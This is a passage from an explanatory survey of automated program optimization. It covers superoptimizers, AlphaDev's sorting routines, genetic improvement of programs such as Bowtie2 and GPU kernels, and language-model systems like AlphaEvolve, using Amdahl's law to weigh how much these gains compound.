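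Massalin could search programs up to 12 instructions long by allowing only a few operations and skipping any program with an obviously wasteful part, such as copying a number and then copying it straight back.

With a full set of instructions, a search can cover only much shorter sequences. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, counted 5,453 possible instructions for Intel's x86 processors, even after limiting the constants and registers. These form 29 million sequences of two instructions and 162 billion of three. By treating sequences that differ only in the names of their registers as one, and dropping instructions that a faster one can replace, they cut the 162 billion to 3.1 billion. Their program could test about 500,000 sequences per second, so this shortened the search from almost four days to less than two hours. But going from two instructions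 to three multiplied even the reduced search by about 2,600, far more than the 52-fold saving. If a fourth instruction did the same, the search would take one processor about six months.

Restricting the search also weakens the guarantee, because the shortest program may use an instruction that the search left out. Massalin's superoptimizer found a seven-instruction program to multiply a number by 625. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, found a six-instruction program. The same Motorola processor has an instruction for calculating memory addresses that can also multiply by 5. The shorter program uses it four times, because 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, and uses two more instructions to move the number in and out of the right kind of register.

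### Why no optimizer can be perfect

Faster computers extend these searches, but no computer could run a perfect optimizer, which would take any program and return the shortest one that does the same thing. To see why, suppose one existed. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P without showing its output and then prints "done". Q prints "done" if P eventually finishes; otherwise it runs forever and prints nothing.

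The shortest program that runs forever and prints nothing is a single instruction that jumps to itself. The perfect optimizer would reduce Q to that instruction if P never finishes, and to something else if P does, so its output would show whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question, called the halting problem, for every program. The perfect optimizer therefore can't exist.

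This argument rules out an optimizer that is perfect for every program, but it doesn't limit how much an imperfect one can gain. It also doesn't apply to loop-free code, which always finishes. Two loop-free fragments that work on 32-bit numbers have a finite number of possible inputs. A solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, can often prove whether the two fragments give the same result for every input. This is why most superoptimizers keep to short, loop-free code.

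### Searching once and keeping the rules

Granlund and Kenner searched in advance and added the results to a compiler, so that programmers wouldn't have to wait hours each time they compiled a program. Their GNU Superoptimizer tries every sequence in order of length, as Massalin's did, but skips some useless instructions, such as those that read a register before it holds a value. Each extra instruction still multiplied the work by 100 to 1,000. Most of their searches took seconds, but some for five-instruction sequences took much of an hour.

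Granlund and Kenner used the tool to improve GCC's code for an IBM processor, the RS/6000. Programs constantly need the result of a comparison as a number, 1 for true and 0 for false. On this processor, the direct method took six or seven clock cycles, longer than using a jump, so researchers at IBM recommended against it. The search found jump-free sequences for all 16 kinds of comparison, none longer than three instructions or three cycles. Some of the processor's designers had given Granlund and Kenner the impression that many of these sequences didn't exist. Granlund and Kenner wrote the sequences into GCC by hand, so the compiler could apply them with almost no extra work.

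Bansal and Aiken automated this last step. Their tool collects instruction sequences from compiled programs, searches for faster replacements, and stores each successful pair as a rule. To match candidates quickly, it runs every sequence on the same two random inputs and compares the results. It puts sequences that match through further tests and finally checks them with a solver. Unlike Massalin, Bansal and Aiken found wrong programs that had passed the quick tests, so they needed the solver's proof.

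The tool could replace up to six instructions with up to three. Once it had its rules, it took less than two seconds to apply them to a whole program. Bansal and Aiken tried it on six small loops that GCC had already optimized, including one that added up an array of numbers and one that drew game graphics, and the loops became 1.7 to 10 times as fast. Some of the largest gains came from instructions that process several numbers at once, which that version of GCC apparently didn't use. On complete programs from a standard benchmark, the gain was only 1% to 5% over GCC and less than 1% over Intel's own compiler.

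### Random changes instead of a complete search

A complete search finds the best program of a given length but can't go far. STOKE, which Aiken and others at Stanford University introduced in 2013, gives up completeness to reach longer programs. It makes a random change to a program, such as replacing an instruction, changing the register it works on, or swapping two instructions. It then gives the new program a cost:

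cost = errors on test inputs + estimated running time

STOKE counts errors in bits, so a program that gets most of the answer right has a lower, and therefore better, score than one that gets it all wrong. STOKE keeps any change that lowers the score, and it keeps a change that raises the score by d with probability e^(−βd), where β is a fixed setting. With β = 1, a change that adds 1 to the score is kept 37% of the time, and one that adds 10 is kept about once in 22,000 times. Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a solution that no single change can improve.

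STOKE's best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a routine in the OpenSSL encryption library. GCC's code computed a 128-bit product by adding the results of four multiplications. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that rearranges the inputs so that a single hardware instruction produces the whole product. It was 1.6 times as fast as GCC's best code and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand for OpenSSL.

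Small improvements to GCC's code would never have led to the faster version, because the two versions use different methods, and almost every program in between is wrong or slower. STOKE therefore also runs searches that start from random instructions and look for any correct program, regardless of speed. A second round of searches then makes the correct programs faster. The whole process took at most 15 minutes on an eight-core processor. On its wider set of test fragments, STOKE consistently matched the code from GCC and Intel's compiler but clearly beat it on only a few.

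### Building code with a solver

*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM that uses a solver to construct the replacement as well as to check it. The solver first looks for a way to connect a few instructions that gives the right result for one input. It then looks for another input on which this candidate fails. If it finds one, Souper adds that input to the requirements and the solver tries again. If none exists, the replacement is correct for every input. Souper first tries replacements that need no new instructions, then those that need one, then two, and so on.

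The zero-instruction case is useful because it can also let the compiler delete other code. For example, one piece of code in the Windows kernel adds 1 to a number from 0 to 31 and tests whether the result is greater than 32. It never is, so the compiler can replace the calculation with the constant "false" and delete any code that would run only if the answer were "true".

Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper on Clang, letting it insert only constants. Clang's program file shrank from 67.2 megabytes to 64.3, a little over 4%, but the new Clang was about 2% slower at compiling C++. They couldn't explain the slowdown. Replacing a calculation with a constant should almost never make a program slower, and earlier versions of Souper had made Clang faster. Much of the saving in size came from removing assertions, checks that developers add to catch bugs, because Souper proved they could never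 fail. With assertions turned off, the saving fell to about 0.6 megabytes, or less than 1%. The first build took 88 minutes with Souper, compared with 13 without it, but a repeat build took only 14 because Souper stores its results.

In Yudkowsky's example, each later round built on the speed gained in the first. Here the first round left the compiler 2% slower, so later rounds had no speedup to build on.

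Souper has probably done more good as a source of suggestions. Its developers gave LLVM's engineers ranked lists of missed optimizations in 2014 and 2015, and the engineers added some of them to LLVM by hand, so everyone who uses the compiler benefits. Sasnauskas and colleagues had no good measure of the benefit to LLVM, but they measured it for Microsoft's compiler, Visual C++. Souper examined 15,846 distinct patterns from the Windows kernel and found more efficient versions of 935. Visual C++ already had many of these optimizations. The team chose 40 of the rest that occurred often and added them to the compiler in a more general form. This made the Windows kernel about 0.1% smaller and Windows 10 as a whole about 0.02% smaller.

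### Combining the searches

*Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) combines complete search, random search and solvers, because they fail on different problems. Its own complete search, LENS, runs instructions forward from the test inputs and backward from the correct outputs, and looks for where the two meet. With 50 instructions to choose from at each of ten steps, two five-step searches would cover about 6 × 10⁸ half-programs instead of 10¹⁷ whole ones. The real saving is smaller, because many starting values can lead to the same result and the backward search has to track all of them.

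LENS was about 11 times as fast as earlier complete searches on average. For Arm processors, this raised the limit on program length from three instructions to five. Phothilimthana and colleagues optimized longer programs one section at a time, allowing any change to a section that didn't alter the whole program's result. This produced programs of 16 instructions within ten minutes, but they weren't guaranteed to be the best possible.

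In the combined system, each search passes on the best program it has found so far. On one fragment of SHA-256, a standard method for computing digital fingerprints of files, random search made the first improvement, and two LENS searches then improved the result. None of the methods found the final version alone. The combined system reliably found the best known program for 29 of 32 test problems, compared with 9 to 16 for earlier superoptimizers. Its best fragments were up to 82% faster than GCC's.

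Massalin's search reached 12 instructions in 1987. By 2016 computers were thousands of times faster and search methods were much better, but the program LENS produced in ten minutes, working section by section, was 16 instructions long. The lengths aren't directly comparable, because LENS chose from a much richer set of instructions. Still, slow growth in length is expected, since each extra instruction multiplies the work of searching.

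### AlphaDev's sorting routines

In 2023 Google DeepMind applied machine learning to the same kind of search. Its system, AlphaDev, builds on AlphaZero, which had learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaDev treats writing a program as a game in which each move adds one instruction, and earns points for code that is correct and fast. With practice, its neural network learns which moves are promising.

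Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, used AlphaDev to write routines that sort three, four or five numbers. The routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written routine in the comparison. The routine for five has 42 instead of 46, and the routine for four matches the human routine's 28. One saving came from a step that finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step makes sure that B is no larger than C, so the routine only has to compare A and B.

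AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs for a task, while a random search modeled on STOKE examined up to 31 trillion. But when Mankowitz and colleagues started the random search from a nearly optimal sorting program, it used less computing than AlphaDev to find equally short routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. AlphaDev still did better on routines with jumps, where a shorter program isn't always faster.

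The new routines went into LLVM's standard C++ library, the first change to that part of the library in more than ten years. They made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. To sort a long list, a program repeatedly splits it into shorter ones and calls these routines only at the end, so it spends most of its time splitting.

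Even the 70% depends on the baseline. Removing one instruction out of 18, or four out of 46, can't make a routine 70% faster. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute part of the gain to code without jumps, which the best human designs also used. They also timed AlphaDev's routines for sorting up to three, four or five numbers against routines built from those designs, and the gain was 4% to 6%. So most of the 70% probably came from replacing an old routine with a better type that people already knew about.

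AlphaDev did better where experts had probably left more room for improvement. Its routine for reading numbers stored in a compact format was about three times as fast as the human version. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) also reports a 30% speed gain for a hashing routine, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup, on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. The paper acknowledges that the method has limits as programs get longer.

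*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) shows that the speedup depends on the length and order of the list. Quicksort, a common sorting method, ran about 1.25 times as fast on 10,000 numbers in random order when AlphaDev's routines sorted the shortest pieces, and the gain shrank as the lists grew. On lists already in order, one version was still around 1.5 times as fast at a million numbers.

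Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The proof took more than three days and covered about 10³² programs, and they considered the same proof impossible for four numbers. A month after publication, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, while the other has 15 and no jumps. The 15-instruction program collects the results of three comparisons through the carry flag, much as Massalin's sign program does, and looks up each number's place in a small table. The proof probably covered only the instructions and program structures available to AlphaDev, so it had the same weakness as Massalin's guarantee.

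Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, without claiming the idea was original. Compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, yet it was 6% to 29% faster in six timing tests.

### From fast fragments to whole programs

By Amdahl's law, making a fragment of code faster can speed up a program only in proportion to the time the program spends in that fragment. Bansal and Aiken's six test loops spent almost all their time on the calculation that the tool improved. A complete program needs rules for thousands of fragments, and most rules rarely apply. On the standard benchmark programs, the tool used about 600 rules to make 28,600 replacements. The 15 most common rules accounted for 80% of these replacements, and the 474 least common accounted for 4%. A longer search would mostly have added rules that are rarely used.

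The common improvements are also the ones engineers are most likely to have built into the compiler already, which explains why the gain over Intel's compiler was smaller than the gain over GCC. The effect grows as superoptimizers succeed, because each improvement that engineers copy into the compiler leaves less for the superoptimizer to find. Sasnauskas and colleagues saw many of Souper's most frequent suggestions disappear from its output as engineers added the same improvements to LLVM.

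A local improvement can also disrupt decisions elsewhere in the compiler. Souper made 2,212 replacements in a set of 12 benchmark programs, again inserting only constants. Five programs became faster and seven slower, and the overall speed score fell from 36.3 to 36.0. The programs also grew by a total of about 2 kilobytes. LLVM partly uses a routine's size to decide whether to copy it into the places that use it, and Souper's changes altered those decisions. With the copying turned off, all 12 programs became smaller.

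Much of a large program's time also goes into things that a fragment's instructions don't show, such as waiting for memory. BOLT sped up Clang by changing where its code was stored. A search that scores short fragments by counting instructions can't find an improvement like that.

Superoptimizers also miss improvements in loops. Bansal and Aiken tested their tool on a loop that goes through a list and doubles each number. Starting from GCC's unoptimized code, it reduced the loop from nine instructions to five. An ordinary optimizing compiler gets it down to three, because it can detect that the program's position in the list carries over from one round to the next and can stay in a register. The superoptimizer looked at only a few instructions at a time, so its code still saved the position to memory and loaded it again. STOKE missed the same improvement, although later versions could handle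 some loops. Newer systems such as SuperCoder use language models to rewrite longer programs that contain loops.

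## What has evolving existing programs achieved?

A superoptimizer builds replacement code one instruction at a time, so it rarely handles more than short fragments. Genetic improvement starts from a complete program, which may have thousands of lines, and searches for a few edits that improve it. In the tutorial *Genetic improvement*, Brownlee, Haraldsson and Woodward (2020) quote the computer scientist Wolfgang Banzhaf, who describes it as genetic programming "starting with a nearly complete program". Genetic programming evolves new programs, usually from random starting points, by a rough analogy with natural selection. The *Living Survey on Genetic Improvement* lists 560 publications in the field.

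In the field's best-known result, evolved edits made a DNA-analysis program more than 70 times as fast on one narrow kind of data. The same edits made it about 27% faster on other data. Another tool, tried on 13 graphics-processor programs, sped them up by about 14% on average.

### One generation, step by step

A genetic improvement tool usually stores each candidate as a patch, a list of edits to the original program. It applies the patch, compiles the result, runs the tests and scores the program. It then keeps the patches with the best scores, combines edits from different patches, adds a few random edits and starts the next round, or generation.

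This toy program calculates the average of a list of ages:

```
1  total = 0
2  check(ages)
3  for age in ages:
4      check(ages)
5      total = total + age
6  return total / length(ages)
```

The routine `check` reads the whole list and stops the program if any age is negative. The programmer meant to call it once, on line 2, but also left a call inside the loop, on line 4. On a list of ten ages, the first call makes ten reads, the loop itself makes ten, and the second call makes ten in each of the loop's ten rounds, for a total of 120. The score is this total, and lower is better. The tests are a few lists of valid ages with known averages.

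Suppose the first generation contains four patches, each with one random edit:

| Patch | Tests | Ages read |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete line 4 | pass | 20 |
| B: delete line 2 | pass | 110 |
| C: delete line 5 | fail | – |
| D: swap lines 1 and 2 | pass | 120 |

The tool discards C, which always returns zero, and keeps A and B because they have the best scores. To recombine them, it puts their edits into one list, shuffles the list and cuts it at a random point. One possible result is a patch that deletes lines 2 and 4. The tool also mutates A by adding a random edit, in this case one that duplicates line 5. The resulting program counts every age twice and fails the tests.

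The patch that deletes both lines wins because it passes every test and reads only ten ages. It also removes the check for negative ages, but the score doesn't penalize this because no test includes a negative age. With one such test, the patch would fail and A would win.

### Seventy times faster on one kind of data

DNA scanners read DNA in short pieces. Bowtie2, a widely used program with more than 50,000 lines of C++, finds where each piece belongs in a reference genome, allowing for mutations and scanning errors. Before Langdon and Harman (2012) set out to evolve Bowtie2 in *Genetically Improving 50000 Lines of C++*, genetic improvement had worked only on what they called toy laboratory programs.

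The search evolved patches using sequences of 36 base pairs (the letters of DNA) from one scanner at the Broad Institute, an American research center, and took about one day of processor time. The final patch changed seven lines. On sequences not used in the search, but from the same kind of scanner, the new version ran on average more than 70 times as fast as the original and found very slightly better matches.

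Langdon (2015), in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing*, then tried the evolved version on eight sets of artificial sequences from GCAT, an independent benchmark. Because GCAT's sequences come from a known genome, it can calculate how many pieces a program puts in the right place. Langdon ran the programs and GCAT scored their answers. Some of the sets contain single sequences, like the training data, while others contain pairs from the two ends of a longer strand. These are the results against the version of Bowtie2 that the search started from:

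| Length in base pairs | Single: speed gain | Single: placed correctly, before and after | Paired: speed gain | Paired: placed correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 89.23%, 89.05% | 23% | 94.47%, 94.03% |
| 150 | 25% | 93.58%, 93.20% | 30% | 91.99%, 91.61% |
| 250 | 23% | 97.14%, 96.04% | 26% | 95.46%, 94.38% |
| 400 | 8% | 98.77%, 96.50% | 25% | 97.79%, 95.65% |

The average gain was 27%, including tests on a later release. On single sequences of 400 base pairs, Bowtie2 ran 8% faster, but the share it misplaced or couldn't place almost tripled, from 1.2% to 3.5%. Few biologists would accept that trade. On sequences of 100 base pairs, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

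Longer sequences don't fully explain why the gain fell from 70-fold to 27%. The gain was 26% on real blood samples from University College London's Cancer Institute, whose sequences were 36 base pairs long, as in training, but came in pairs. Bowtie2 has separate code for combining the results from the two ends of a pair, and the search had never worked on that code.

### Why the gain was so large, and why it doesn't compound

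A program can run 70 times as fast only if at least 69/70 of its original running time, or 98.6%, went into work it could avoid on that data. Experts rarely leave that much waste in the jobs they tune a program for. Langdon acknowledges that nobody had optimized the original Bowtie2 for this task, so it was likely to be weak there. The starting version was also a beta, an early test release.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline here too. Bowtie2 replaced an older program, Bowtie, which can't handle some kinds of mutation. In Langdon's 2013 comparison on the Cancer Institute's data, Bowtie was faster than the original Bowtie2 but slower than the evolved version. For anyone who could use Bowtie instead, the evolved version's speed advantage on that data was therefore less than 26%.

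A second 70-fold gain on the same data would require 98.6% of the remaining time to be avoidable, and the first gain is no reason to expect that. Gains on different kinds of data don't multiply, because a user runs the program on one kind at a time. Langdon recommends running the search again whenever the data change. This would produce a collection of programs, each faster on its own kind of data, but it would not make the search better at finding edits.

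The edits did survive further work on the program. Bowtie2's developers made hundreds of changes between 2011 and 2014. These included three of the seven evolved edits, which the developers may have made without knowing about the search. This is good evidence that at least those three were sensible. Langdon added the other four to the 2014 release, which made it 31% to 39% faster on GCAT's paired sequences, again with some loss of accuracy.

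Langdon contrasts one day of computing for the search with the developers' two and a half years of work. But the developers had other aims. Their changes raised accuracy on GCAT by up to about 4 percentage points, while the evolved edits lowered it.

### Evolving code for graphics processors

GEVO, a tool from Arizona State University, applies the method to a wider range of programs. It edits kernels in LLVM's intermediate representation, the simplified form that Clang translates source code into before producing machine code. In *Genetic Improvement of GPU Code*, Liou, Forrest and Wu let it run for 48 hours per program on an Nvidia P100 chip.

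GEVO keeps a population of 256 candidates and starts each with three random edits. An edit can copy, delete, move, replace or swap instructions. A copied instruction may refer to a value that doesn't exist in its new position, so GEVO substitutes another value of the right type. Even with these repairs, typically only 5% to 30% of single edits give a valid program, while recombining edits that have already passed gives one up to 80% of the time.

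The main test was Rodinia, a standard set of programs for graphics processors. GEVO made 13 of them 13.87% faster on average than the compiler's fully optimized code. The best became 43% faster, and three didn't improve. Allowing errors of up to 1% in the output raised the average only to 15.47%. Liou and colleagues checked the winning programs on held-out inputs, though these came from the same random generator as the inputs used in the search.

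The most common improvement was to remove synchronization instructions, which make parallel threads wait for one another. Programmers often add more than they need. On the P100, the hardware's scheduling made some of them unnecessary for certain patterns of memory use. Liou and colleagues warn that removing them is risky in general. Code that depends on one chip's scheduling may fail on another.

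GEVO also changed programs to reuse results they had already calculated and to skip some rounds of loops, and it deleted branches that the test inputs never reached. Deleting a branch may be useful specialization if the program will never receive inputs that need it. Otherwise it is the same mistake as removing the age check in the toy program.

### Training a model in less time by stopping sooner

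GEVO's largest gain was on ThunderSVM, a library for training support vector machines, an older kind of machine-learning model. Liou and colleagues used GEVO to change the main training kernel and scored each version on its speed and the accuracy of the trained model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the kernel became 3.24 times as fast, and accuracy on the official test images rose from 98.37% to 98.5%.

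The paper reports a 50% gain for the whole training job, but describes it both as a 50% cut in time and as a 50% rise in speed, which would cut the time by only a third. By Amdahl's law, the kernel took about 72% of the original time if the job's time was halved, and about 48% if its speed rose by 50%. On a second dataset, for predicting people's incomes, the kernel became 2.93 times as fast and the whole job gained 24.8%.

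The evolved kernel appears to get most of its speed by ending training sooner. Training a support vector machine takes many small adjustments, which stop once progress has slowed enough, and GEVO's edits seem to have changed that stopping condition. Stopping sooner would normally make the model slightly worse, but accuracy on MNIST improved, and Liou and colleagues couldn't yet explain why.

On a much larger set of 8 million digits, the evolved version of ThunderSVM cut training time from 1,182 minutes to 121, while accuracy fell from 100% to 99.997%. The edits carried over to more data of the same kind, with an even larger speedup. But ThunderSVM already lets users loosen the stopping rule, so a fairer baseline would be the original program with a looser setting. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

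### New hardware and everyday use

Graphics processors suit genetic improvement partly because their hardware changes quickly. A program that experts tuned for one chip may be poorly suited to its successor. *Genetically Improved Software* (Langdon, 2015) reports a sevenfold speed-up for StereoCamera, an image-processing program, on a graphics processor much newer than the program. Gains like this can recur with each generation of chips, because existing code doesn't take full advantage of the new hardware.

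*Genetic improvement of GPU software* (Langdon, Lam and colleagues, 2017) surveys StereoCamera and four other cases. In one, genetic programming converted part of the compression program gzip from C into parallel code. It also substantially improved NiftyReg, which aligns medical images, and BarraCUDA, which matches DNA sequences, both of which already ran in parallel. The largest gains were on pknotsRG, which predicts how RNA molecules fold, but people helped write the new code.

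A large speed-up in one kernel can produce a much smaller one in the whole program, as BarraCUDA shows. *Improving CUDA DNA Analysis Software with Genetic Programming* (Langdon, Lam and colleagues, 2015) reports a speed-up of more than 100 times on one important kernel, again with some code written by hand. *Genetically improved BarraCUDA* (Langdon and Lam, 2017) reports that the whole program became up to three times as fast. If both figures applied to the same job, the kernel would originally have taken about two-thirds of the running time, and speeding it up further would gain almost nothing.

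BarraCUDA's developers adopted the evolved version, and users had been downloading it regularly for more than a year when Langdon and Lam wrote. Adoption is useful evidence because inventors in this field usually test their own methods. Langdon is an author of every study of Bowtie2 and BarraCUDA described here.

Other deployed systems fix bugs. Saemundur Haraldsson and colleagues described one in 2017 for Janus Manager, scheduling software used at a rehabilitation center. After the last user logged out each evening, the system turned inputs that had caused errors that day into tests, then searched overnight for edits that removed the errors. In just over six months it fixed 22 bugs. Facebook's SapFix also proposes fixes, which engineers review. Such tools need review because a patch can pass the tests without properly fixing the bug, as some patches from the earlier research tool GenProg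 did.

The program Janus Manager repaired its own code while in commercial use, which is closer to self-improvement than most of the cases here. But fixing a scheduling error one night didn't help it find a fix the next night.

### Improving a program that evolves programs

A genetic programming system spends much of its time running candidate programs, so using genetic improvement to speed up the system comes close to improving the process that makes the improvements.

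Researchers have applied genetic improvement to genetic programming software several times. López-López, Trujillo and Legrand (2019) worked on a library called Beagle Puppy in *Applying genetic improvement to a genetic programming library in C++*, and Langdon (2020) worked on a system called GPquick. The most detailed figures come from Langdon's *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter* (2025), which covers GPengine's interpreter, the part that runs the evolved programs.

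Langdon first spent a week rewriting the interpreter by hand to use newer Intel instructions and process 64 test cases at once, which made it about four times as fast. Langdon then ran Magpie, a genetic improvement tool, on the result. Magpie's local search adds or removes edits in a single patch instead of keeping a population. It could also borrow code from Langdon's earlier drafts and from Intel's documentation, which supplied 4,893 functions.

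Magpie made five runs of 100,000 steps each, and all five found the same three edits. Two of the edits disabled a step that cleared the upper half of each number, which wasn't needed because the program later threw that half away. The third replaced "equal to" with "greater than or equal to", which takes the processor one fewer instruction and gives the same result here because the number could never be greater.

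The three edits together gained 2%, compared with a factor of four from the hand rewrite. The 2% is a reduction in the number of instructions executed, which Langdon measured because that count varies less between runs than time does. The saving in time may differ. BOLT, for example, made Clang much faster while barely changing its instruction count.

Langdon then removed unused code, reducing the line count from 310 to 114, and made five more runs. These found only the same three edits. The edits resembled the best ones from the previous version of the interpreter, on which Langdon and Hanna (2026) had run Magpie in a companion study. The best patch contained none of the borrowed code.

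Magpie is a separate program that doesn't use GPengine to search, so this wasn't a second round of self-improvement. Using the faster interpreter in the search would have made little difference anyway. Magpie took more than half a second to create, compile and test each candidate, mostly because of the compiler. Running the tests took only about 5 milliseconds, or 1% of that time. By Amdahl's law, even an interpreter that took no time would have made the search only about 1% faster.

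A system that spent nearly all its time in the interpreter would gain almost the full 2%, so it could try about 2% more candidates in the same time. But Magpie had tried about a million patches across the ten runs without finding a fourth useful edit, so trying 2% more probably wouldn't have found one. The feedback gain, k, is close to zero in either case.

### Where the attempts go

GPengine's interpreter also provides a full count of what happened to the candidates. In the second set of runs, the average results for each 100,000 attempts were:

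| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeat of a patch that Magpie had already tried | 32% |
| Failed to compile | 30% |
| Compiled but failed when run | 23% |
| Passed all the tests | 16% |

About four-fifths of the compile errors came from edits that used variables that didn't exist at that point in the code. Some newer tools reduce this waste by using a language model to propose the edits.

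Most of the candidates that passed were no improvement. In the first set of runs, about three-quarters of new patches passed, but Langdon attributes this largely to edits in unused code. The share that passed fell to under a quarter once that code was gone. A high pass rate can therefore mean that the edits have no effect.

A neutral mutation is an edit that doesn't change a program's observable behavior. Such mutations are common even in code that the tests run. Earlier studies that Liou and colleagues cite found that 20% to 40% of all mutations are neutral. Neutral mutations can be useful, because an edit that makes a program faster without changing its answers counts as neutral under the tests. The search has to sort through all of them to find the few that save time.

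Many edits are neutral because later steps cancel their effect. If a program calculates 7 and then checks only whether the number is greater than 5, changing the 7 to an 8 doesn't change the answer. The more deeply a calculation is nested inside others, the more later steps there are that could cancel a change to it. Langdon (2022), in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, suggests that this may be why evolution stagnates, because selection has no differences to act on if most changes never reach the output. Langdon recommends avoiding deeply nested programs.

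The gains can come early in a run and then stop. In the first set of GPengine runs, at least half of the correct programs that used the fastest number format had exactly the same score as the best one. Once the search had found the three edits, it kept producing variants with extra edits that had no effect on speed. A longer run would not have made the interpreter any faster.

GEVO was also run on Hotspot, a Rodinia program that simulates the temperature of computer chips. The running time fell over about 60 generations, but the error rate jumped in generations 5 and 34. Later edits brought the errors back down. The final version depended on three edits that gave an error of about 0.3% when applied separately but less than 0.1% together. Liou and colleagues conclude that a stricter error limit from the start would have prevented GEVO from reaching the best version.

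Each edit to GPengine worked independently, so a search that added one edit at a time could find them all. The same search would probably have missed Hotspot's combination of edits under a strict limit, and the lack of improvement that followed would have looked like the end of the possible gains.

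## What do language models add to the search for faster code?

Genetic improvement tools make their edits almost blindly. Nearly a third of Magpie's patches for GPengine, for example, didn't compile. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so its proposals are more often valid. It has also learned published techniques, and it can replace a program's algorithm instead of adjusting a line or two. An evaluator still has to run and time every proposal.

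Researchers using language models have typically made small test programs 10% to 50% faster than good compilers make them. On systems that experts had already tuned, such as Google's, they have sped up single kernels by 20% or 30% but saved around 1% across whole systems.

### A different way to count

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change that a conventional compiler would miss. A function counts all the 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to k. The original program examines each number bit by bit, which takes about 19 million steps if k is a million.

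Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrote the function to handle one bit position at a time. The lowest bit is 1 in every second number, the next bit is 1 in two numbers out of every four, and so on, so the program can use division to find the number of 1s in each position without checking each number. A million has 20 binary digits, so the new program needs about 20 rounds.

A superoptimizer that handles only short, loop-free code couldn't make this change. A tool that makes random edits would have to produce most of the new loop at once, because a half-finished version gives wrong answers. The model could write it in one step because the trick is standard arithmetic that people have written down many times.

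Models also produce broken code less often, at least in familiar languages. In the main test by Mikek and colleagues, 51% of the model's rewrites passed every test. With GEVO, typically only 5% to 30% of single edits produced a valid program. The two studies used different programs and tests, but the model was also making much larger changes.

### Google's 23%, 1% and 0.7%

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose the edits in an evolutionary search. The system keeps a database of programs and their scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It puts several of these programs into a prompt, with their scores and any background the engineers add, and asks one of Google's Gemini models for an edit. It then applies the edit, runs the engineers' evaluator on the new program, and stores the program with its score. The evaluator runs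 easy tests first, so weak candidates never reach the tests that need more computing.

An earlier Google system, FunSearch, used millions of proposals from a smaller model to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals and can evolve hundreds of lines. Because it tests so few candidates, it can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one. But it works only where engineers can write an automatic evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation.

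One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a better one. The new rule didn't change the arithmetic, so it couldn't make the answers wrong. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

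Amdahl's law shows how these two figures fit together. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 of its former time, or 81.3%, which saves 18.7%. If p is the kernel's original share of the training time, then

p × 0.187 = 0.01

so p is about 0.053. The kernel took up about 5% of training, and even a kernel that needed no time at all would have saved only that 5%. A second 23% speed-up would save about 0.8% of the new, shorter training time. The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

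The 0.7% comes from Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if its processors are idle, so that processing power is stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then

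score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 16 cores and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.125, m is 0.8 and the score is about −7.5. The job goes to the machine with 4 free cores. On the other one, it would have left 14 cores with only 2 gigabytes of memory between them.

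This figure has the best evidence of the three. Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. Google then installed it throughout its data centers, where measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues call the 1% cut in training time "corresponding" to the kernel's speed-up, but they don't describe a separate measurement.

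Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same three figures and adds that the scheduling formula had been in use for more than a year. For the kernel work, AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert effort with days of automated experiments according to the announcement, but several months of effort according to the paper.

AlphaEvolve also sped up one configuration of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for running language models, by 32% by editing code that a compiler had already optimized. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, but the chip-design software that runs later in the process independently found the same improvement, so this edit may have added nothing to the finished chip.

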